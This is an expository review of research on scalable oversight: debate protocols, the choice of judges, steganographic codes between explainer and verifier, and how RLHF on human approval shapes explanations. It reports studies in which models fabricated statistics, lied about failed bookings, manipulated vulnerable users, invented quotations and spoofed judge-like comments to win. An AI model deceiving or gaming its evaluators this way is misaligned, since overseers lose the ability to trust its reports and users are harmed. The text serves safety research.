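Subliminal learning can be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it vanished when training adjusted all of a model's parameters instead of adding a small set of new ones. It also weakened or disappeared when the model's standing instructions changed after training. But Tang and colleagues found transfer in a small model after adjusting all its parameters, so a developer should not rely on this training method to prevent it.

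### Changing the reader or the text

A reader from another model family may catch errors that a copy would miss, but family is only a rough guide to how much two models' errors overlap. It is better to test candidate readers on questions with known answers and, among those that are accurate enough, choose the one whose errors overlap least with the explainer's. In further experiments by Goel and colleagues, weaker models labelled training data for stronger ones, and the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes, which supports choosing a reader that differs from the explainer. Adding readers to a panel likewise helps little if they all make the same mistakes.

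Different readers can still follow the same bad explanation, so each reader should answer the question before seeing the explanation. Combining several writers does not solve this problem either. Pal and colleagues built explanations by having two models propose each sentence and a third choose the one it found least surprising. Readers averaged 38–40% accuracy with these explanations, compared with 39% with reasoning from the best single model.

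Paraphrasing the explanation before the audience reads it can break codes that depend on exact wording. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023), Roger and Greenblatt found that after paraphrasing, even the best codes they tried carried no more than about 3 bits of hidden information per kilobyte of text. But one bit is enough to tell a verifier whether to accept or reject. Paraphrasing also keeps the literal meaning, so "Mike is wearing a hat" could still carry a hidden message if the explainer and verifier had agreed on what mentioning a hat would mean.

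A fresh reader has no prior agreement with the explainer. Li and Bowling tested the effect of new listeners by replacing the listener 50 times during training. They then measured how regular the resulting language was, where a score of 1 means that similar objects always get similar messages. Regularity rose to 0.59 with replacement and fell to 0.51 without it. New listeners also learned the language developed with replacement faster.

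Replacing listeners made the language more regular only when the change was abrupt. With ten listeners replaced one at a time, regularity stayed at about 0.56, because the speaker could keep its old code and still communicate with the other nine. When the researchers replaced all ten at once, it again reached 0.59. Even in one of the most regular languages, "bg" meant a black square, which a person could learn but not guess.

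A developer can periodically reset a language model audience to its original state, as Kirchner and colleagues did with both of their models. The reset reader should not see earlier exchanges, because newcomers in the experiment by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues learned existing codes by watching others use them, even when they were too weak to invent a code themselves. Resetting a copy does not remove the errors it shares with the explainer, so it cannot replace a reader that makes different mistakes.

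When people are the final audience, a fixed reader that learned from human language can be a better training partner than one that learns alongside the explainer. When Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four speakers with such a listener, three did better with people and one did slightly worse. Using a fixed reader brings back the risk that the explainer will learn that reader's weaknesses. A developer can watch for both problems by regularly giving the same explanations to the training partner, a fresh copy and a few people. If only the training partner is doing better, the explainer is learning to satisfy that partner alone.

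## Choosing the judge of a debate

Debate gives a second model a reason to point out the explainer's errors, which a verifier or a peer reader has to find unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information.

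"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to recognize the force of these points but doesn't have to think of them.

Training therefore favours whatever this judge accepts after hearing the opponent's best reply within the limit. Irving and colleagues hope that the debater telling the truth will usually win, because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they treat this as a claim to test. Whether it holds depends heavily on the judge, since a correct refutation doesn't help if the judge can't tell that it is correct.

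### What a faultless judge could decide

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they take to solve, to work out how much debate could expand the range of questions a limited judge can decide. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

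| Who helps the judge | What the judge can decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Questions it can answer itself in polynomial time (the class P) | Do these numbers add up to 500? |
| One prover, who supplies a written proof | Questions where a "yes" has a proof short enough to check (NP) | Is there a route through these 50 towns shorter than 900 km? |
| Two debaters who play perfectly | Questions that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take (PSPACE) | Can the first player force a win in Go with a limited number of turns? |

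In the Go example, the debaters settle the question by playing the game. The judge only has to know the rules and count the score.

The result for two debaters assumes that the judge makes no mistakes in its small task, that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and that both play perfectly. No real debate meets these conditions, and Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy.

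### Halving a disputed sum

A short debate can settle a long calculation, such as a disputed sum. Suppose a list has 1,024 whole numbers, each from 0 to 99. The judge has time to add two numbers or look up one entry, but not to add the whole list. The true total is 50,000, and Alice claims it is 50,006.

Alice must also state a total for each half of the list. If her two totals don't add up to 50,006, the judge rejects her claim at once. If they do, at least one is false, and Bob, who has added the list himself, points to a false one. Alice must then split that half the same way, and ten halvings reduce 1,024 entries to one.

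| Entries in dispute | Alice's total | True total |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,024 | 50,006 | 50,000 |
| 1–512 | 25,306 | 25,300 |
| 257–512 | 12,706 | 12,700 |
| (six more halvings) | | |
| 389–390 | 107 | 101 |
| 389 | 63 | 57 |

The judge looks up entry 389, finds 57 and rules for Bob, having done ten additions instead of 1,023. If Alice had told the truth, her total for every half that Bob challenged would have been correct, so her best policy is to state the right total at the start. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

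### When the judge makes a systematic error

Suppose that 16 of the entries end in a handwritten 1 that the judge always reads as a 7. The judge reads the other 1,008 correctly, so a test on random entries would show 98.4% accuracy. Alice again claims 50,006, but hides the extra 6 in entry 700, reporting 27 instead of 21. Bob correctly challenges the false half every time, which leads to entry 700. The judge reads it as 27 and rules for Alice. A dishonest Bob could use the same 16 entries against an honest Alice by challenging whichever half contains one of them.

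The first experiment on debate showed a similar pattern. Irving and colleagues trained a judge to recognize handwritten digits from six visible pixels. Two programs saw the whole image, claimed different digits and took turns revealing pixels. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% with debate. Its errors with random pixels were scattered across the digits, but the lies that succeeded in debate were concentrated on 8 and 9. The judge was particularly easy to convince that a 5 was an 8. The rules probably contributed, because debaters could reveal only the pixels that formed the digit, so an honest debater couldn't show a gap where an 8 would have a line.

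*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to allow for systematic errors by the judge. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob, whose job is to refute Alice, may overrule the judge on any questions he chooses, up to a share ε of the total. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any set of errors of that size.

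In the disputed sum, an ε of 2% would let Bob overrule the judge on 20 entries. With this protection, Alice could no longer defend the exact total of 50,000, because changing a single entry changes the total. She could still defend the less precise claim "at least 48,000", because even if Bob set all 20 entries to zero, the total would fall by no more than 1,980.

On real questions, Bob can't list in advance every answer he would overrule. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy about each question as it comes up. Resetting the copy each time keeps its choices consistent, and the designer can test it on sample questions to check that it doesn't overrule too often. But the copy might have to work out a great deal beforehand, and Irving has no firm solution to that.

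The share ε also depends on which questions it covers. The judge misreads 1.6% of the entries on the list, but trained debaters might send nearly every dispute to one of those misread entries. The designer can see which questions trained debates produce, but this doesn't reveal how often the judge gets them wrong. An error rate measured on ordinary questions may be far too low for these questions.

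In the discussion of the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. Irving replied that a team of experts with more time could sometimes provide better answers to compare with. Otherwise, developers might raise ε until the debates stop being useful and then lower it a little. Irving acknowledged that this sets ε by what keeps debates useful rather than by what is safe. Another objection is that Alice would have no chance on some narrow questions. If a claim depended on only 15 entries, Bob could overrule the judge on all of them.

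Using several judges is a simpler remedy. Voudouris (2026) argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that juries help when the jurors' errors are mostly unrelated, but can make matters worse when the jurors share a bias. If a misleading argument fools each of three jurors 20% of the time, independently, it fools a majority only 10.4% of the time. If the argument instead appeals to a shared bias and fools each juror 60% of the time, it fools a majority 64.8% of the time. Debaters who train against a jury have an incentive to look for arguments that appeal to shared biases.

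### When neither side can find the flaw

Bob won the original dispute because he could add the list himself. Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,024 ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but finding it would mean factoring the number, which neither debater can do. Bob has to guess ten times in a row which half of the remaining ranges to challenge, so he has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false claim.

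Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument in *Debate update* (2020). They didn't think the prime example would defeat a real debate, because an honest debater could explain why failing to find a factor proves so little. They were more worried by debates between people about physics problems, where a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The dishonest debater keeps adding plausible subclaims, each of which is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. After many steps, a debater with a wrong answer has plenty of false but plausible statements to build on.

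A more careful judge doesn't solve this problem, since almost every step the judge examines is correct. Honest arguments can look the same, with many steps and an opponent who insists one of them must be wrong. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew up, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a single step to rule for the right side, which they think is probably too much to ask.

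An expert judge can still help by allowing the argument to be shorter. An expert accepts concepts that would have to be built up from simpler steps for a layperson, and a flaw is harder to hide in an argument with fewer steps. But Barnes and Christiano also warn that experts are often confident for good reasons that no reasonably short argument could convey to a layperson, because those reasons rest partly on experience. Debate before a lay judge may never bring out that kind of knowledge.

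### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Theorists have tried to change the rules so that an honest debater can win without finding the flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that the honest side can win in a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own calculation is short.

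Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the short debate and change Bob's task. It runs as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, states an answer and breaks it into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim to examine and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
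4. Alice breaks that subclaim down further, and the process repeats until a person checks the last one.

Alice earns reward when Bob's probabilities shift from his earlier ones in the direction she predicted, and the stakes grow with each round. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces Bob's probabilities.

In the prime example, Bob can now give each half of the possible factors a 50% chance of containing the factor, each quarter 25%, and so on. Alice doesn't know where the factor is, so she can't tell which of these numbers is too high or too low, and she gains almost nothing from her false claim.

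Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can hold a dishonest Alice's average reward down in this way, with computing power not much greater than hers. An honest Alice can win if two conditions hold. The first is that she can answer every subclaim that might come up. The second is stability, which means that small doubts about the subclaims must not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim has at most a chance δ of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρδ, for some small number ρ. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated its main theorem. The version of July 2026 fixes the error.)

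For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. This claim is stable with ρ = 4, since overturning a few studies leaves the majority intact. In the disputed sum, each step has only two subclaims, one for each half, and the total is right only if both are right, so ρ is 2. The protocol's proven saving over writing out the full argument requires ρ to be much smaller than the number of subclaims, so no saving is proven for the sum.

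When Alice is honest but has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her true claim. This is safer than accepting a false claim, but it rules out many of the long, delicate arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano. The protocol also relies on the person's verdict in the last round, so it doesn't protect against a judge who misreads certain entries.

### Judges who lack facts and judges who lack skill

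Debate is meant for judges who are less capable than the debaters. In 2018, AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks, so Irving and colleagues suggested testing debate by hiding information from the judge. The debaters would then have an advantage in knowledge rather than in reasoning. Much of the early research followed this suggestion, using questions about long stories.

Opinions of debate differ because early experiments had different results. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people one or two turns of argument about a story they had no time to read in full, and the arguments did not make their answers more accurate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used longer debates before judges who could not see the story. The researchers hired half of New York University's debate team, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Judges did significantly better with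 debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models and found that debate helped both non-expert people and weaker models. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

Debate helped much less when the judge could see everything. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested model judges on mathematics, code, logic and images. When nothing was hidden, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, and it could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

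In the story experiments, debate may have helped mainly by finding the relevant passage, since a judge who hasn't read a story can still recognize a decisive quotation. The good results in those experiments are therefore weak evidence that debate can help a judge understand a difficult program when the judge already has all of it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this harder case with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed and defended a solution, a critic running the same model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The baseline was the same procedure without a critic. The score averaged the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge couldn't do well by always approving.

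| Task | Debater | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |

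The gap in ability between debater and judge does not explain these results. It was almost the same in the first two pairs, at 8.5 and 8.7 points, but the critic helped in only one of them. (With simpler instructions, the gain in that pair was 7.3 points.)

Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarizing them. Both conditions were missing in the pairs that gained nothing, where judges checked the solution much less often after a critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can measure both conditions before training begins.

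Where the critic helped, the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough if the models have not been trained for debate.

### How oversight changes with the gap

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied the capability gap more generally, using four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a wargame. It measured the gap with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means roughly ten-to-one odds of winning. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but oversight succeeded less often in all four games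 as the overseen system became stronger.

A developer should therefore expect any fixed judge to become less reliable as the debaters improve. But the results for the five pairs suggest that the size of the gap is a poor way to choose between two particular judges.

### People with beliefs of their own

People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Irving and colleagues list this first among their reasons to worry about debate. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors. Two recent experiments tested whether debate can overcome such beliefs.

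Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds with AI advisers. Each claim had an expert-verified answer. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and the participants could question them.

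| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about the same amount. It was clearly better than consultancy only for the mainstream group, whose members often gave up correct answers when a lone adviser argued against them. They gave up correct answers in 22.9% of their consultancy sessions and 8.6% of their debates.

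Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on claims about little-known technologies, such as whether supersonic airliners ever flew commercially. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued opposite sides. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no clear difference.

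The gain is statistically significant, but part of it may only reflect people abandoning their false beliefs. The percentages fit 38 of 92 people answering correctly at first and 53 later, and 53 is not clearly better than the 46 expected from guessing.

Combining judgments helped more. When small groups voted after the debate, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate added nothing. Judgments made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total, so a developer who kept only them would need several times as many judges.

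Both experiments mainly tested people who lacked facts. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their claims were hard because they were unfamiliar and that judging them did not require long chains of reasoning. Neither experiment shows that laypeople can judge a debate about a proof or a complex program.

### Models in the judge's place

Carro and colleagues put the same debates before several models.

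| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The large models probably had most of the facts already, so the debate could add little. The smallest model in the table ended at about the level of guessing, so the debate seems to have changed many of its correct answers to wrong ones.

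People gained more from debate than most of these models but still ended up less accurate than all of them except Gemma. A designer who only needs a correct verdict on such claims would do better with a large model. The comparison is slightly unfair to the people, since Carro and colleagues selected half of them for their false beliefs. Models instructed to hold false beliefs were also hard to correct. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%.

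Giving model judges the characteristics of particular people may make them more accurate. Rahman and colleagues gave models the demographic profiles and COVID-19 beliefs of human participants. These judges reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for the same kind of judge without a profile.

Adding members helped panels of models less than it helped panels of people. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries scored 89.61%, while the best single judge scored 89.55%. *SLMJury* attributes the small difference to the strongest judges making mostly the same mistakes. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate until they agreed, the copies' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Outnumbered copies gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of seven that mixed models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The members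 of these panels also had different personal profiles, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

### Training against a fixed judge

In most of these experiments the debaters were not trained on the judge's verdicts, so they could not learn its weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues did train their debaters, on competition mathematics. One model played both the solver and the critic. The judge, which was weaker and stayed fixed during training, could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. It gave eight verdicts on each exchange, and the solver's reward was the share in its favour, while the critic's was the remaining share.

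The solver trained without a critic exploited the judge partly by adding comments written to look like the judge's own. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. The solver trained with a critic did not do this. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the answer key. Accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key could not tell when to stop training, so this stability matters more than the two-point gain.

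In early trials, the critic also exploited the judge's preference for length. Its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won almost every debate. A limit of 50 to 150 words fixed this, but it also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error at length. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrain them. They contrast their result with that of Wells and colleagues (2026), whose solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

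Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic learned to invent quotations from the solver's work, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply. The reply had made no difference with the stronger judge. A developer who must use a weak judge should therefore allow at least one reply.

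The solver's answers improved even though the debate was full of bluffs and capital letters. So a transcript that is useful for training may be a poor explanation to show a person.

Another experiment shows how the judge can limit what debate achieves. Kenton and colleagues used known answers to train the critic to tell whether a solution was correct, and it learned to do so accurately. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent to reward true statements reliably.

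### Expert, layperson or model

A layperson is a reasonable judge when the dispute can come down to a claim that any careful reader can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a debate over a large change to a program that comes down to which version of a library the company is running, which anyone can look up without understanding the program. When the dispute depends on contested facts, the experiments support choosing several laypeople who don't all start with the same belief and having them vote separately.

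An expert is the better judge when even the last step requires knowledge of the field. Irving and colleagues give the example of a long proof in which the dispute narrows to whether a "free functor" is unique. A layperson may have to take both sides' claims about that on trust. None of the experiments described here used experts as judges, so the case for them is theoretical. Experts with the same training may also share blind spots that debaters could learn to exploit.

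In training, a model will usually have to judge most of the debates. A developer can train it to predict people's verdicts, as Irving and colleagues suggest, and check it by comparing its verdicts with people's on the same debates. A model trained this way learns people's systematic errors along with their good judgment. To choose among existing models, the developer needs a set of problems with known answers to test whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

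Whoever judges, the developer should repeat these checks during training, using disputes that the trained debaters produce. Experts with plenty of time can re-examine a sample of them. The acceptable number of errors depends on the use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* confines its argument to low-stakes settings, where a few mistakes do little harm and further training can correct them. If one wrong verdict could be disastrous, a judge with a good average record is not enough, because debaters will look for the cases where the judge fails.

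## Laypeople and experts as the audience

AI developers sometimes ask people to judge debates, but more often ask them which of two answers from a model is better or whether a single answer is right. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect many such ratings, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the language model to earn high predicted ratings. What the language model learns therefore depends on who the raters were, how much they knew and how much time they had.

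### Readers with three to ten minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affects people's ability to judge a model's output, using models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve difficult problems.

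Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the arguments and had three minutes for each question. Ten students of computing or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. None of the evaluators knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted | Evaluators' error rate |
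|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; people's judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions; people's preferences between chatbot answers | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs; passing two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' correctness barely changed. The figures for wrong answers cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which problems it failed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

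Before training, the model often argued for one answer and then drifted into defending the other, which was easy to notice. After training, it argued consistently, and the evidence it invented was more believable. In one case it made up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who could not follow a program relied on their own tests, usually three to five simple ones, and wrong programs often passed them all. One program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. Judging work by readers' approval can therefore reward illegibility if readers fall back on a check that the work can pass.

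Wen and colleagues used an artificial reward for the programming task. Evaluators in a pilot wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest official tests. This made the exploit easy to find, but it still misled real people. When the reward was true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often.

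The freelancers were experienced readers and the students were experienced programmers, so these evaluators were not laypeople in the usual sense. On the reading task, they mainly lacked time. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had read the passages without a time limit. A developer with a similar task should therefore try giving raters more time before looking for better-qualified ones. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability, so the experiment doesn't show how much expertise would have helped.

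The models were small even by 2024 standards, but *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. In that study, RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. The answers also contained more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true.

### Users whom a model can manipulate

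A model usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But when developers train on feedback from users, the conversation may reveal what kind of person the user is. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) explored what a model could do with that information by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

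When all the users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged people to use drugs or steal if they said they wanted to. When its booking tool failed, it told users the booking had succeeded, because they could not see the error and disliked hearing about errors.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in a therapy-like setting respond well to harmful encouragement. Their descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users were independent. The model learned to give the vulnerable users harmful encouragement and everyone else sensible advice. It still did so when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, so it could identify vulnerable users from other clues.

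A developer who read a random sample of these conversations would find almost nothing wrong. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) also showed no difference from the original model. Adding safety examples to the training data, up to 75% of the total, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

Having another model veto harmful conversations before training worked better but could also backfire. In the booking task, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead discouraged users from travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. The vetoing model was a second audience, and training produced behavior that both it and the users would accept.

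No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble. The experiment shows that a model can learn during training to find and exploit a small vulnerable group, but it can't show how many real users would reward such treatment.

OpenAI had a milder problem with real users in April 2025. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward for an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that users who tried the update before its release liked it, while some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

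That episode doesn't prove that the ratings caused the flattery, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) has since analysed how preference data can shift a reward model, and so the language model trained with it, towards agreeing with users. It recommends using this kind of analysis to audit how developers collect feedback.

### Persuasion by quantity of facts

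A model can also win people over by giving them more facts than they can check. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models in conversations with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Telling them to provide facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, while telling them to appeal to moral values worked less well than the simple instruction.

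When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, but 78% were accurate.

Optimizing for persuasion had a similar but smaller effect. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then had open models send the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidate replies. These models became 2.3 points more persuasive, and their share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points.

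The false claims seem to have been a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. In the most persuasive settings, a conversation contained 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% (between six and seven) were inaccurate. An average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate. A chat typically lasts nine minutes, which is too short to check 22 claims.

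Lay raters of explanations face the same difficulty, although judging whether an explanation is correct differs from forming a political opinion. A developer could limit the number of claims in an explanation, or have someone check a few at random and withhold the reward if any of those is false. Either rule would discourage the explainer from adding doubtful facts.

### Why an explanation feels clear

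People often think they understand a mechanism until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zips and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

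A rater who only reads an explanation never has to try explaining the subject themselves. A developer who wants to know whether laypeople understood an explanation should have them write it out in their own words before they rate it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion of understanding may grow as AI makes answers easier to obtain, since people may feel that they know whatever they can quickly look up.

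Simple wording can make laypeople too confident in judging scientific claims. Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues (2017), in *When Science Becomes Too Easy*, gave laypeople real science articles written either for the public or for experts. After reading the popular articles, people agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their judgment of them. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes an experiment that changed only the vocabulary of medical arguments, replacing technical terms with familiar words. Readers of the easier version also felt less need to consult an expert, though they still needed one to judge the claim.

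Lay raters would therefore reward a model for writing simply, which helps them follow the text but also makes them less likely to question it. They might also penalize honest doubt, since *Individual Uncertainty and the Uncertainty of Science* found that laypeople trusted a scientific text less the more they noticed that its findings were tentative. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other features that people like in an explanation whether or not it is accurate, including greater length, more causes and an empty label for the thing being explained.

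The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that such preferences can be exploited together. People can't investigate everything, so they use the feeling of clarity as a sign that they have thought enough. Nguyen describes how a manipulator could produce that feeling without the understanding that normally causes it. Someone who understands a subject sees how its parts connect, and can quickly classify new cases and explain them. A conspiracy theory offers the same pleasures, because a single hidden enemy explains every event. Its inventor doesn't have to make it fit the facts, so they can design it entirely for ease. The theory only has to feel clear early enough that people stop investigating before they find its flaws.

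Nguyen presents this as a plausible hypothesis that needs more evidence, and adds that no one has to intend the harm. A bureaucracy may adopt a numerical score for good administrative reasons and still leave people with a false sense that they understand what it measures. Training an AI on lay approval could have the same effect by favouring explanations that make readers feel they can stop inquiring. The danger is greatest where mistakes have no obvious consequences. A false account of a social trend may never cause a failure as visible as the collapsed bridges that result from a false theory of bridge-building.

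### What experts resist

Irrelevant technical detail can also make an explanation more satisfying, and researchers have compared this effect in novices and experts. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate good and bad explanations of psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble imagining another person's point of view, while the bad one merely restated the finding by saying that they make more mistakes when judging what others know. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the logic.

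*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the results. All three groups (81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience course and 48 experts) preferred the good explanations. The irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and the students, but not to the experts, who liked good explanations less when they included it. The students' ratings suggest that a little training in a field is not enough to protect people from this effect.

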